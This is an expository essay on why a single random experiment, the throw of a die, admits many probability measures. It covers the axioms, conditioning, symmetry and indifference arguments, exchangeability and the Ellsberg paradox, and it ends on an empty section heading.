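# Probability and information: why one random experiment admits many probability measures

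## One die and its possible probability measures

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertain results. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each thing that might happen and gives rules for calculating some of these numbers from others. The French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began its systematic study in the 1650s, in letters about games of chance, and the throw of a die is still its standard example. Mathematicians agree almost entirely on the rules, but the rules do not determine which numbers a person should start from.

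Suppose someone throws a die under a cup and asks three people for the probability that it shows a six. A guest, who knows only that the die looks ordinary, answers one sixth. The die's owner, who put a weight inside it years ago and has since found that six comes up about half the time, answers one half. A friend, who has lifted the edge of the cup and seen a six, answers 1. None of them has made a mistake. They give different answers about the same throw because they have different information, meaning everything a person knows that bears on the result, including the object, the way someone throws it, past results and the present one.

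### What the axioms require

Each answer belongs to a complete assignment of probabilities, and stating one takes a few definitions. The outcome space is the set of all possible results of an experiment. For one die, it is the numbers 1 to 6. Someone has to choose this set. Border (2021) points out in *Lecture 1* of a Caltech course that the usual choice for a coin is heads and tails, but that one could add landing on edge or a dog snatching the coin out of the air. An event is any set of outcomes, and it occurs when the actual result is one of its members. "Even" is the set of 2, 4 and 6, and "at least five" is the set of 5 and 6. Six outcomes give 64 events, counting the empty set and the whole outcome space.

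A probability measure is a rule that gives every event a number, subject to axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. In the English edition, Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, first requires that the events form a closed system, so that joining, intersecting or subtracting two events always yields another event, and that the whole outcome space is itself an event. The remaining axioms concern the numbers:

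- P(A) is at least 0 for every event A.
- P(whole outcome space) = 1.
- If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Infinite outcome spaces need one more axiom, which a single die does not call for.

By the addition rule, the probability of any event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, so six numbers determine the probabilities of all 64 events. Conversely, any six nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 define a probability measure if each is assigned to one face and the probability of an event is the sum over its faces. These sums are never negative, the sum over all six faces is 1, and the sum over two events with no face in common is the total of their separate sums, so every axiom holds. Mathematically, a measure that gives 0.9 to the face with one spot and 0.02 to each of the others is as good as one that gives every face 1/6. There are infinitely many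 such measures, because five of the numbers can be any nonnegative numbers that sum to at most 1, and the sixth is then determined.

Kolmogorov described his axioms as consistent but incomplete, and did not regard this as a defect, since different problems call for different measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) makes the same point about starting values: the axioms give only the 1 for the whole space and the 0 for the empty set, and any others must come from elsewhere. Equal probabilities for the faces of a die are so familiar that they can look like a rule of the theory. In *Probability Theory Refresher*, Norton explains that the theory grew out of games whose outcomes were commonly equally probable, and that teachers have kept using those games because they are simple. His counterexample is a misshapen die whose faces have different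 sizes. To show a six, it must come to rest on the small face opposite, where it is unstable, so a six is less probable than a one.

### Three measures for the same die

The uniform measure gives each face of the die a probability of one sixth, usually justified by the symmetry of the cube. A loaded measure might give six a probability of 0.5 and every other face 0.1. A degenerate measure might give six a probability of 1 and every other face 0, which is extreme but satisfies the axioms.

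| Measure | Each face from 1 to 5 | Six | Even | At least five | Mean throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 3.5 |
| Loaded | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Degenerate on six | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The mean throw is the sum of the faces, each multiplied by its probability. For the loaded measure this is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5.

Because their measures differ, the three people should value the same bet differently. Suppose each can bet one euro at even odds that the throw is at least five. The guest, who uses the uniform measure, should expect to lose a third of a euro on average and should refuse. The owner, who uses the loaded measure, should expect to gain 20 cents on average and should accept. The friend has seen the six and is certain to win a euro.

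Two different measures can agree on a few of these figures. For example, a measure that assigns one half to face 1 and one half to face 6 has the same probability of "even" (0.5) and the same mean (3.5) as the uniform measure. But it assigns zero to the other four faces, and its probability of "at least five" is 0.5 instead of one third.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

Now suppose that the friend reveals only that the throw is even. The tool for this is conditional probability, the probability of an event A once one takes another event B as known:

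P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

Norton describes conditioning on B as a move to a smaller outcome space. One removes every outcome that B excludes, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1 again. With 1, 3 and 5 removed, the guest's uniform measure gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3 each. The owner's loaded measure gives 2 and 4 a probability of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7 each, and 6 a probability of 5/7. The degenerate measure does not change. In each case the new probabilities satisfy the axioms, so conditioning turns one probability measure into another.

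If the friend had said "odd", the guest and the owner would both have given probability 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5. They disagreed only about the probability of six relative to the other faces, and "odd" rules out six. Under the degenerate measure, the probabilities given "odd" are undefined, because the formula would require division by zero.

Since P(A and B) equals both P(A | B) × P(B) and P(B | A) × P(A), one can turn a conditional probability round. The result is Bayes' theorem:

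P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

With the uniform measure, P(even | six) is 1, so P(six | even) = 1 × (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, as before. The theorem is more useful when A is a hypothesis about the die itself. Suppose a drawer holds one die that follows the uniform measure and one that follows the loaded measure, and a person takes one without looking, giving each a probability of 1/2. The probability of an even throw is then the average of 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.6. If the throw is even, the probability that the die is the loaded one rises from 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 7/12, about 0.58. The probability that the throw is a six rises from 1/3, the average of 1/6 and 1/2, to 5/9, about 0.56.

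Striking out the odd faces but still treating the two dice as equally probable is an easy mistake, and it would give about 0.52. D'Agostini (2016), in *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, reports the same kind of error from audiences at his talks. He shows them six boxes of five balls each, containing from none to five white balls. He picks a box at random, draws a ball, which is white, and puts it back. Most people rule out the box without white balls but keep the other five equally probable, and so give the next ball a probability of 3/5 of being white. The correct figure is 11/15, about 0.73, because boxes with more white balls are more likely to yield a white one, so the draw makes those boxes more probable.

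### Probability given information

In D'Agostini's example of the boxes, the probability of white rises from 1/2 to 11/15 after the draw, although the contents of the box have not changed. Someone who walks in afterwards, unaware of the draw, would still answer 1/2 and would be right to. In his view, the probability therefore cannot be something inside the box. He writes it as P(E | I), where I is the information a particular person has at a particular time. An earlier article, *Teaching statistics in the physics curriculum*, reads this notation as "the probability of E given I".

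In *The Foundation of the Theory of Probability* (1948), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger observed that people who know different things will expect the same event with different degrees of confidence, and so may give it different probabilities. In a passage quoted by D'Agostini, he wrote that when we speak loosely of the probability of an event, we should always understand "probability with regard to a certain given state of knowledge". On this reading the guest, the owner and the friend do not contradict one another, because each gives the value of P(six | I) for a different I, much as three people in different towns can give three correct distances to Rome. Two people would contradict each other only if they gave different numbers for the same information, and it is harder to say whether even then one of them must be mistaken.

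The notation requires care about what I contains. The essay *Probability is in the Mind* illustrates this with a pack of four cards, including the aces of spades and hearts, from which a player holds two. If the player truthfully answers yes to "Do you have at least one ace?", the probability of a pair of aces is 1/5, since five of the six possible hands contain an ace and one contains both. If the player answers yes to "Do you have the ace of spades?", it is 1/3, since only three hands contain that card. The first answer doesn't reveal which ace the player has, so it leaves more hands possible. The probability after that answer is therefore 1/5, even though the player must have the ace of spades or the ace of hearts and learning that they have a specific one would raise it to 1/3.

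The I in P(E | I) also differs from the B in P(A | B). The ratio formula applies when B is "even", which is an event in the die's outcome space, but not when I is "the die has a weight inside it", which is not a set of throws. One way around this is to enlarge the outcome space, as the drawer example did in effect, with twelve combinations of die and face. But this requires probabilities for the dice in the drawer, which raises the question of where those numbers come from. The other way is to treat P(E | I) as the starting measure and look for principles that lead from a given I to particular numbers.

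### When a measure is legitimate

People compare a probability measure with credences, chances and relative frequencies. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A chance is a probability supposed to belong to the physical world, whatever anyone believes. For a die, it would belong to the mechanism, the physical process made up of the die, the throw and the surface it lands on. A relative frequency is the share of trials in which an event occurred. The three can differ even in simple cases. LSE's *Probability*, a chapter of an online course, describes a coin wired to a bomb that destroys it after one flip. If that flip lands heads, the relative frequency of heads is 1, though the coin seemingly could just as well have landed tails. People still dispute which of the three, if any, a probability really is, and Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) reviews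 nine conceptions.

A measure can therefore be called legitimate in different senses. The weakest sense requires only that it satisfy the probability axioms. Assigning one half to each of three faces violates them, because the probabilities sum to more than 1. All three measures in the table satisfy the axioms, as do infinitely many others that nobody would use for a real die.

A stricter requirement is that the measure fit the information a person has. The uniform measure fits what the guest knows, but the friend, who has seen the six, could not defend using it. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes asking audiences for the probability of heads with a coin that, unknown to them, has two heads. They answer 50–50, which is sensible given what they had reason to believe and depends on their trust in him.

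The same answer fails a different test, which requires the measure to match the long-run frequencies. That coin will land heads every time, and the owner's die will show about 300 sixes in 600 throws, whereas the expected number under the guest's measure is 100. The match need not be exact. Norton notes that 100 throws cannot give each face a relative frequency of one sixth, because 100 is not divisible by 6, and that even for a fair coin the probability of exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is only about 0.08. One can expect the frequencies to settle near the probabilities as the number of trials grows.

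The friend's measure is hard to reconcile with this test because it gives six a probability of 1, yet the die shows a six in only about half of its throws. One can reply that the friend is speaking only of this throw. Another reply follows from *A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026), which defines probability as a relative frequency that has become stable over many repetitions. On this account a probability belongs to a repeatable experiment under stated conditions, so different numbers for "the same" die belong to different experiments. If somebody places a die on the table with the ace up every time, the frequencies of the six faces are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. That is a probability measure for placing the die, and it does not conflict with any measure for throwing it.

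## A die known to be symmetrical

The guest at the cup answered one sixth after only a glance at the die. Suppose an inspector has examined the same die, found its edges equal and its material uniform, and knows nothing about the throw that would favour one face over another. The inspector will also answer one sixth, with better grounds. The oldest way to state those grounds is to count cases.

### Equally possible cases

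In 1718 the mathematician Abraham de Moivre defined the probability of an event as the number of chances by which it may happen divided by the number of all chances. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 version, the best-known statement of what is now the classical definition, adds that the cases must be "equally possible", by which he meant that we are equally uncertain about their existence. A die has six such cases, three of them even, so the probability of an even throw is 3/6.

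The weak point is the phrase "equally possible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, possibility does not come in degrees, so the phrase seems to mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes, a critic of the rule, named it the principle of indifference and reworded it to avoid the phrase. In his version, alternatives have equal probability relative to a person's knowledge if that person knows of no reason to favour one over another. This may still be circular, according to the encyclopedia. People almost always have some evidence about coins or dice, and that evidence is balanced. The obvious way to explain "balanced" is that the evidence makes the alternatives equally probable.

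### Six or not six

A second difficulty is that the principle gives a probability only after someone has chosen the alternatives, and the probability depends on that choice. If the results of a throw are divided into "six" and "not six", a person who sees no reason to prefer either would give each a probability of one half. Applying the principle to the same division for every face gives each face one half, so the six probabilities add up to 3, although the axioms require 1.

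Even sensible ways of dividing the outcomes into equal cases can give different probabilities. Two dice can show eleven different totals, so treating the totals as equally likely gives 12 a probability of 1/11, rather than the 1/36 it gets when the ordered pairs of faces are treated as equally likely. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* opens with a remark by the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange that the only difficulty in estimating a probability is enumerating the cases.

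With infinitely many cases, there may be no division that looks natural. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the standard example in 1889. He asked how probable it is that a chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) drawn at random is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if all directions from a point on the rim are equally probable, 1/2 if all distances from the centre are, and 1/4 if all positions of the chord's midpoint are.

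### Turning the cube

The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes thought that the principle of indifference misdescribed what people do when they assign equal probabilities to the sides of a coin or die. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, a draft chapter of his textbook, Jaynes (1994) wrote that "we have not merely 'equal ignorance'" but also positive knowledge that the problem is symmetrical, and that the pull towards equal probabilities disappears without this knowledge. To turn the knowledge into numbers, he used a requirement from *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) that two problems with the same prior information should receive the same prior probabilities. He called this indifference between problems, as opposed to indifference between events.

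His own illustration is a coin with its two sides interchanged. The argument for the inspector's die has five steps. In it, p(1), p(2) and so on are the inspector's probabilities, and the ink of the numbers is assumed to be too thin to affect the die's motion.

1. Somebody wipes the numbers off and prints them again after turning the whole pattern, so that the 6 now stands where the 1 stood. Write q for the inspector's measure for the reprinted die.
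2. Any throw that would have shown a 1 before the reprinting now shows a 6, because the cube itself is the same. So q(6) = p(1).
3. The inspector's information about the reprinted die matches the information about the original in every respect. It is a uniform cube with the usual arrangement of numbers, and nothing in what the inspector knows of the throw distinguishes one face from another. By Jaynes's requirement, q(6) = p(6).
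4. Therefore p(1) = p(6).
5. The same holds for every other pair of faces, because some rotation of the cube carries any face to the place of any other. Six equal numbers that add up to 1 are each 1/6.

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it occupying the same space, since any of its six faces can go on top and the cube can then take four positions around the vertical axis. Four of these rotations move the 1 to where the 6 was. The new pattern has to be a rotation of the old one, because another reshuffling could put the 1 next to the 6 instead of opposite it, which would make the reprinted die recognisably different.

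The owner of the weighted die can accept every step except the third. If the weight lies opposite the 6, then after the reprinting it lies opposite some other number, so the owner's information has changed. The owner can therefore keep the probability of one half for six.

Symmetry gives no reason to assign "six" and "not six" equal probabilities, because no rotation carries one face onto the other five together. *What makes a probability question well defined part II* points out that anyone who assigns one half to a 1 would have to assign one half to each of the other five numbers as well, because the information does not distinguish them. The six probabilities would then add up to three, which violates the axioms. One half might still be a reasonable answer for somebody who has heard only that something called "six" may or may not happen and does not know that a die is involved.

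Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied the same method to Bertrand's circle. The problem does not specify exactly where the circle lies, so its answer should stay the same if the circle shifts slightly. He showed that only one of the candidates meets this condition, the measure that makes all distances of the chord from the centre equally probable and gives 1/2.

Van Fraassen distinguishes symmetry arguments that are truly a priori from those that assume a contingent symmetry, one that might not have held. The inspector's argument is of the second kind, because one has to examine a cube to find out whether it is uniform. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Dicing With Maths*, an ordinary shop die is slightly unfair because some faces have more holes drilled for spots than others, while makers of casino dice fill the holes with paint of the same density as the die and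 often work to a tolerance of 0.0005 inches. For a shop die, step 3 holds only approximately, so the probability of one sixth is also approximate.

### Which solids are fair by symmetry

If the cube is stretched into a box with two square ends and four equal long sides, rotations still carry one end to the other and any long side to any other, but never an end to a side. The symmetry argument therefore gives each end the same probability a and each side the same probability b, with 2a + 4b = 1, but does not determine a. In Jaynes's terms, one may choose the measure freely on a part of the problem that the symmetry cannot reduce further, and the symmetry then determines the rest. For a cube, there is no such choice because rotations carry any face to any other.

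In 1989 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Joseph Keller asked which solids are fair in this way. According to *How Chaotic (or Random) Is the Dice Throw?* (Strzalko, Grabski and colleagues, 2011), their answer was that a convex solid with flat faces is fair by symmetry exactly when its symmetries can carry any face to any other. Geometers call such a solid an isohedron. The familiar gaming dice with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 faces are isohedra, and MathWorld's *Isohedron* counts 30 kinds, some of which are infinite families. Every isohedron has an even number of faces, so no seven-sided die can be fair by symmetry.

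Diaconis and Keller also showed that a solid can be equally likely to land on each of its faces without being an isohedron. One example is made of two identical pyramids joined base to base, with both tips cut off parallel to the base and equally far from it. If the cuts are close to the tips, the solid almost never lands on the two new faces, and if they are close to the base, it almost always does. Somewhere in between, there must be cuts that make all the faces equally probable. Diaconis and Keller called such solids fair by continuity. The position of these cuts depends on the mechanical properties of the die and the table, so finding it requires an experiment or a mechanical calculation.

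Hurst and Hyde (2026) show how hard that can be in *A Probability Model for Pentagonal Prism Dice Rolls*. They recorded 41,068 results from eleven sizes of seven-sided dice, each with two pentagonal ends and five rectangular sides. A machine sent the dice down three ramps and let them fall about a foot onto hard laminate. Hurst and Hyde compared the results with a simple geometrical estimate, in which the probability of a face is the share of all directions from the die's centre that pass through it.

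| Height (mm) | Centre of end to corner (mm) | Estimated share landing on an end | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 10.9 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 11.8 | 8.8 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 13.0 | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 17.8 | 7.2 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The estimate missed by more than three standard errors for nine of the eleven sizes. Hurst and Hyde suggest that as a tall die bounces and gradually loses energy, it reaches a stage where it can still tip from an end onto a side but not back, so it ends up on a side more often than expected from its geometry. A formula with two constants fitted to the data agrees with the results for all eleven sizes, but they do not derive it from mechanics.

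The 13.0 mm die was designed to make all seven faces nearly equally likely. If they were exactly equally likely, it would land on an end in 2/7 of throws, or about 0.286. The observed frequency of 0.296 is within about one standard error of that. The experiment recorded only whether a die landed on an end or a side, so the claim that the five sides are equally likely still rests on the symmetry argument.

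A die that is fair by continuity rather than by symmetry is fair only for a certain kind of throw. *Asymmetric dice are unfair* (2020) concludes from a two-dimensional model that one can always bias an asymmetrical die by rolling it at a different speed. In *Putting Rigid Bodies to Rest* (2025), Baktash, Sharp and colleagues designed dice shaped like a kitten and an armadillo, each with three equally likely resting positions, but their calculation assumes a random starting orientation and negligible momentum.

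### What the symmetry of the die leaves open

Even for a perfect cube, the probabilities can depend on the throw. In Jaynes's example, somebody holds a symmetrical coin heads up and drops it one inch onto a table. He wrote that it might be quite reasonable to give heads a probability of 2/3 and tails 1/3. The interchange argument doesn't rule this out, because interchanging the sides produces a different problem, in which the coin starts tails up. Strzalko and colleagues found a similar effect in computer simulations of dice, where the die was most likely to land on the face that started lowest.

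Suppose the inspector drops the die from a height of one inch with the 6 on top, and judges that it will still show a 6 with probability 0.5 and each other face with probability 0.1. This is the same measure as the loaded one in the earlier table, although this die is not loaded. Step 3 fails here because reprinting the numbers would put a different number on top at the start, which would change the information.

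If the inspector does not know which face was on top, step 3 holds again. Jaynes insisted that one must then return to equal probabilities, whatever frequencies earlier repetitions have produced. Direct calculation gives the same result. The 6 was on top with probability 1/6 and another face with probability 5/6, so the probability of a 6 is 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/6. But the result is 1/6 only because the calculation assumes that each starting position has probability 1/6.

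In *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, the physicists Caves, Fuchs and Schack argue that assigning a probability to heads unavoidably involves a judgement. The distribution of a coin's mass is a fact, they say, but it does not determine the probability of heads, because the result also depends on how the toss starts. One can apply a symmetry argument to the starting conditions too, but only by assigning probabilities to them, which is a judgement. A more detailed model of the toss only moves the judgement to an earlier stage, such as the state of the surrounding air. In their view, calling a coin fair already means assigning equal probabilities to its sides.

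Jaynes agreed that a coin has no physical probability of its own. He concluded that if measurements have shown a die to be perfectly symmetrical, a lasting excess of one face is evidence about the thrower. His view differs from that of Caves and colleagues on the requirement in step 3. Jaynes held that consistency requires equal probabilities wherever information is equal, and that a person's opinions count only so far as facts support them. Caves and colleagues hold that two people who agree on all the facts may legitimately start from different probabilities.

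The disagreement matters little for the inspector, who has already judged that nothing known about the throw distinguishes the faces and would find it hard to defend a preference for the 3. It matters more for someone who accepts every measurement of the cube but suspects, without being able to say why, that the thrower favours sixes. The axioms allow that person's measure. Jaynes would ask what information the suspicion rests on, while Caves and colleagues could accept it as a different starting judgement.

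## A die known to be loaded, but not towards which face

Suppose the owner tells the guest that the die under the cup has a weight inside it. One face comes up with probability 0.5 and each of the other five with probability 0.1, but the owner will not reveal which face the weight favours. Nothing the guest knows distinguishes the faces, so the reprinting argument for the inspector's die applies to the loading too, and each face has probability 1/6 of being the favoured one. The probability of a six on the next throw is then

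P(six) = 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

The guest now knows that the die is loaded but still gives a six probability 1/6, because each face seems equally likely to be the favoured one. If the favoured face has probability a, each other face has (1 − a)/5, and averaging over the six possible loadings gives a/6 + (1 − a)/6 = 1/6 for every a. If a = 0.5, a guest who thinks that cheats usually favour the six, and gives that loading a probability of 1/2, gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

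Giving each face a probability of one sixth can look wrong because none of the possible loadings gives any face that probability. *Probability is in the Mind* illustrates the dispute with a coin known only to be biased. A frequentist, who takes probability to be a long-run frequency, refuses to give heads 0.5, since that is the one value the coin cannot have. A Bayesian, who takes probability to express a person's information, gives 0.5. The frequentist is talking about a long run of tosses and the Bayesian about this toss, so they need not disagree about the coin. The essay also includes an uncertain recollection of a lawsuit over a military draft lottery, in which someone complained that the slips were badly mixed and the judge replied, "To whom is it unfair?" The weighted die is unfair to anyone who bets against the owner, but two guests who know equally little about it can bet with each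 other on equal terms.

### Two throws

Once there are two throws, the guest and the inspector give different answers. If the die favours six, two sixes in a row have probability 0.25, and otherwise they have probability 0.01. For the guest, therefore,

P(two sixes) = 1/6 × 0.25 + 5/6 × 0.01 = 0.05 = 1/20,

while the inspector, who treats the die as fair, says 1/36. Dividing 0.05 by the probability of the first six gives 0.3 as the guest's probability of a second six after a first. The increase comes from what the first six reveals about the weight. A six is five times as probable if the die favours six as it is if the die favours some other face, so by Bayes' theorem one six raises the probability of that loading from 1/6 to 1/2. The next throw is then a six with probability 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

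| | Inspector (fair die) | Guest (favoured face unknown) | Owner (die favours six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six on the first throw | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Two sixes in a row | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Six after one six | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Six after two sixes | 0.167 | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| Same face twice, whichever it is | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the guest does as well as the owner because two throws match with probability 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.3 whichever face the weight favours. A ticket that pays one euro for a matching pair is worth 30 cents to both of them and about 17 cents to the inspector.

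A person can learn a lot about a coin without changing the probability they assign to heads on a single toss. Somebody hears first that a coin may have any bias, then that it is biased, then that one side is twice as probable as the other, and finally that this side is heads. If they treat the two sides alike until the information distinguishes them, their probability of heads is 1/2 at each of the first three stages and 2/3 at the last.

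The probability of two heads in a row is more sensitive to what the person has learned. If all biases from 0 to 1 are equally probable at the first stage, it is 1/3. At the third stage it is the average of 4/9 and 1/9, about 0.28, and at the fourth it is 4/9. The effect of the second stage depends on the person's initial probabilities. If all biases were equally probable, an exactly fair coin already had probability zero, so ruling it out leaves the probability of two heads at 1/3. If the person first gave a fair coin a probability of 1/2 and spread the rest evenly over the other biases, ruling it out raises the probability of two heads from 7/24 to 1/3.

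### When the order of the throws does not matter

The guest's probability for the second throw depends on the first, even though earlier throws do not affect the die. Two throws are independent if learning the result of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so these throws are not independent for the guest. They are independent for the owner, who has nothing left to learn about the weight. Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* that independence would poorly describe how people reason about an urn of red and blue marbles with unknown contents. If the draws were independent for them, a hundred reds in a row would give them no reason to expect another red.

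The guest's throws do have a weaker property. The series six, six, one has probability

1/6 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0057,

where the three terms in the brackets stand for a die that favours six, one that favours one, and the four remaining loadings. The series six, one, six and one, six, six have the same probability, because the same factors give the same product in any order. A series of trials is exchangeable for a person when, as here, its probability depends only on how often each result occurs and not on the order.

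The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti regarded this as the more basic judgement. It concerns only the results of throws, which anyone can observe, and not the loading. A person need not make this judgement about every series, because the order of the results matters if the owner might swap the die halfway through or if its edges wear down. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that for de Finetti exchangeability expressed a person's information and was never a physical property of the series.

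His representation theorem starts from that judgement and arrives at something like the guest's calculation. According to *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024), he established it in the 1930s for trials with two possible results, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later gave it its most general form. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) presents the version for any finite number of results, which covers a die. Assume that a person can imagine throwing the die any number of times, and that series of every length are exchangeable for that person. Then there is exactly one way of distributing probability over the possible measures for a single throw such that, for every series,

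P(series) = average of p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × p₆^n₆.

Here p₁ to p₆ are the probabilities that one such measure gives to the six faces, and n₁ to n₆ count how often each face occurs in the series. Each measure's weight in the average is its probability. For the guest, six measures have weight 1/6 each and the rest have weight 0.

The theorem implies that anyone with exchangeable beliefs will reason as if the die had a fixed but unknown bias and each throw gave them a little more information about it. The "as if" matters to people who hold that a probability is always somebody's belief, because an "unknown probability" makes no sense to them. De Finetti, who denied that chance exists, could still use "unknown probability" as shorthand. The guest could state a probability for every possible series of throws without mentioning a bias, and those probabilities would completely determine the weights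 in the average, so the weights add nothing to the guest's beliefs about throws. The die in this example also contains a piece of metal, whose position is an ordinary physical fact that one can be ignorant of. The theorem makes it unnecessary to suppose that the 0.5 is a second physical fact.

Exchangeability also leads to definite expectations about frequencies. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) derives from the theorem that the relative frequencies converge to a value that the person may not know beforehand. For both the guest and the inspector, the expected number of sixes in 600 throws is 100. The inspector thinks the actual number will be near 100. The guest is practically certain that it will be near either 300, with probability 1/6, or 60, with probability 5/6. Before the series begins, the guest's probability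 of a six on each throw is therefore 1/6, but the guest does not predict 1/6 as the long-run frequency.

### Why short series need a correction

The theorem requires that the series could go on for ever. Suppose six cards numbered 1 to 6 are shuffled and dealt one by one. Every order has probability 1/720, so the series is exchangeable, and the first card is a six with probability 1/6. But the second card cannot also be a six, and no mixture of loaded dice can reproduce that. In a mixture, the probability of two sixes is the average of p₆ squared, which is never smaller than the square of the average of p₆, here 1/36. A fair die gives exactly 1/36 and any uncertainty about p₆ gives more, whereas the cards give 0.

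The discrepancy shrinks with larger packs. With 60 cards, ten of each number, the probability of two sixes is 10/60 × 9/59, about 0.0254. With 6,000 cards it is 0.02775, compared with 1/36, or 0.02778, for independent throws of a fair die. In a discussion beneath the essay by Herrmann and colleagues, the first author explains that every finite exchangeable series is a mixture of draws without replacement, as from a pack of cards, and that such draws become harder to distinguish from independent throws as the series gets longer. Diaconis and the statistician David Freedman analysed the size of the difference in 1980. For a die the correction rarely matters, because one can usually throw it again.

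### Boxes of known and unknown content

D'Agostini's game with six boxes has the same structure, since he returns each ball after drawing it, which makes the draws exchangeable. The first white ball gives the boxes with one to five white balls probabilities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 5, so the next ball is white with probability 11/15. He notes that his audiences' usual answer, 3/5, would be correct if somebody had removed the all-black box before the random choice. After a run of five or six white balls, they make the opposite error and trust the all-white box too much. Its probability is about 0.71 after five white balls and reaches 0.989 after about twenty.

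Before drawing any ball, he also lets the audience check that another box contains five white balls and five black ones. Everyone agrees that the probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both this box and the unknown one. He then offers an imaginary prize for drawing a white ball and asks which box people would rather draw from. Most scientists see no reason to prefer either. In other audiences, including people with jobs of high responsibility, a sizable proportion, often a majority, definitely prefer the box they have inspected.

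Next he moves the prize to black, and the same people still want the inspected box. Their two choices are inconsistent, because if white is less probable from the unknown box than from the inspected one, black must be more probable from the unknown box. They soon concede when he explains that drawing from the unknown box is equivalent to drawing from 15 white and 15 black balls, since it makes no difference that the balls are in separate boxes. He reports this from many talks and gives no counts, but the pattern is well known.

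### The Ellsberg paradox

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg made it famous. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and chooses between bets that pay 100 dollars:

| | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
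| Bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose red over black, and also "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". In each case they take the bet whose probability they know, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". But someone who prefers red because it is more likely to win must think red more probable than black. Adding yellow to both bets adds the same probability to each, so this person should also prefer "red or yellow". No probability measure is consistent with both choices.

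The choices also violate axioms of rational choice that Savage published in 1954, which imply that a person acts as if using a single probability measure. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that people who make these choices violate the axioms deliberately and consistently. Savage was among those who kept their preferences after reflection.

One can put a single measure on the contents of the urn. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives each of the 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow a probability of 1/61. The expected number of black balls is then 30, so black has probability 1/3 and the person should be indifferent between red and black. The guest made the same calculation with loadings instead of mixtures.

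D'Agostini's audiences know that he picked the box at random from six, so they face a two-stage lottery with known probabilities at both stages, whereas Ellsberg's subjects aren't told how the urn was filled. Halevy (2007) found in *Ellsberg Revisited* that attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty tend to go together, and one could suspect that both come from difficulty with the arithmetic.

The suspicion is right only about the lotteries, according to an experiment that Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*. They taught one group how to reduce a two-stage lottery to a single probability, and taught a control group the basics of a foreign language. The lottery lesson removed almost all of the aversion to two-stage lotteries but had no significant effect on the aversion to unknown probabilities, whether the uncertainty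 came from urns or from the prices of foreign securities. In the control group, the correlation between aversion to symmetrical two-stage lotteries and aversion to unknown urns was 0.64. Among the people who had learned the method, the link was weak and no longer significant. This result is consistent with D'Agostini's audiences changing their minds once he has explained the sum, and it suggests that the same explanation would not persuade Ellsberg's subjects.

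Not everyone dislikes unknown probabilities, however. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three securities, each paying out in one of three events. One event had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn. A model with one uniform measure was the better fit for 44.8 per cent of the subjects, and a model that allowed for unknown probabilities was the better fit for 42.9 per cent. On average, the subjects were only mildly averse to unknown probabilities.

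### A set of measures instead of one

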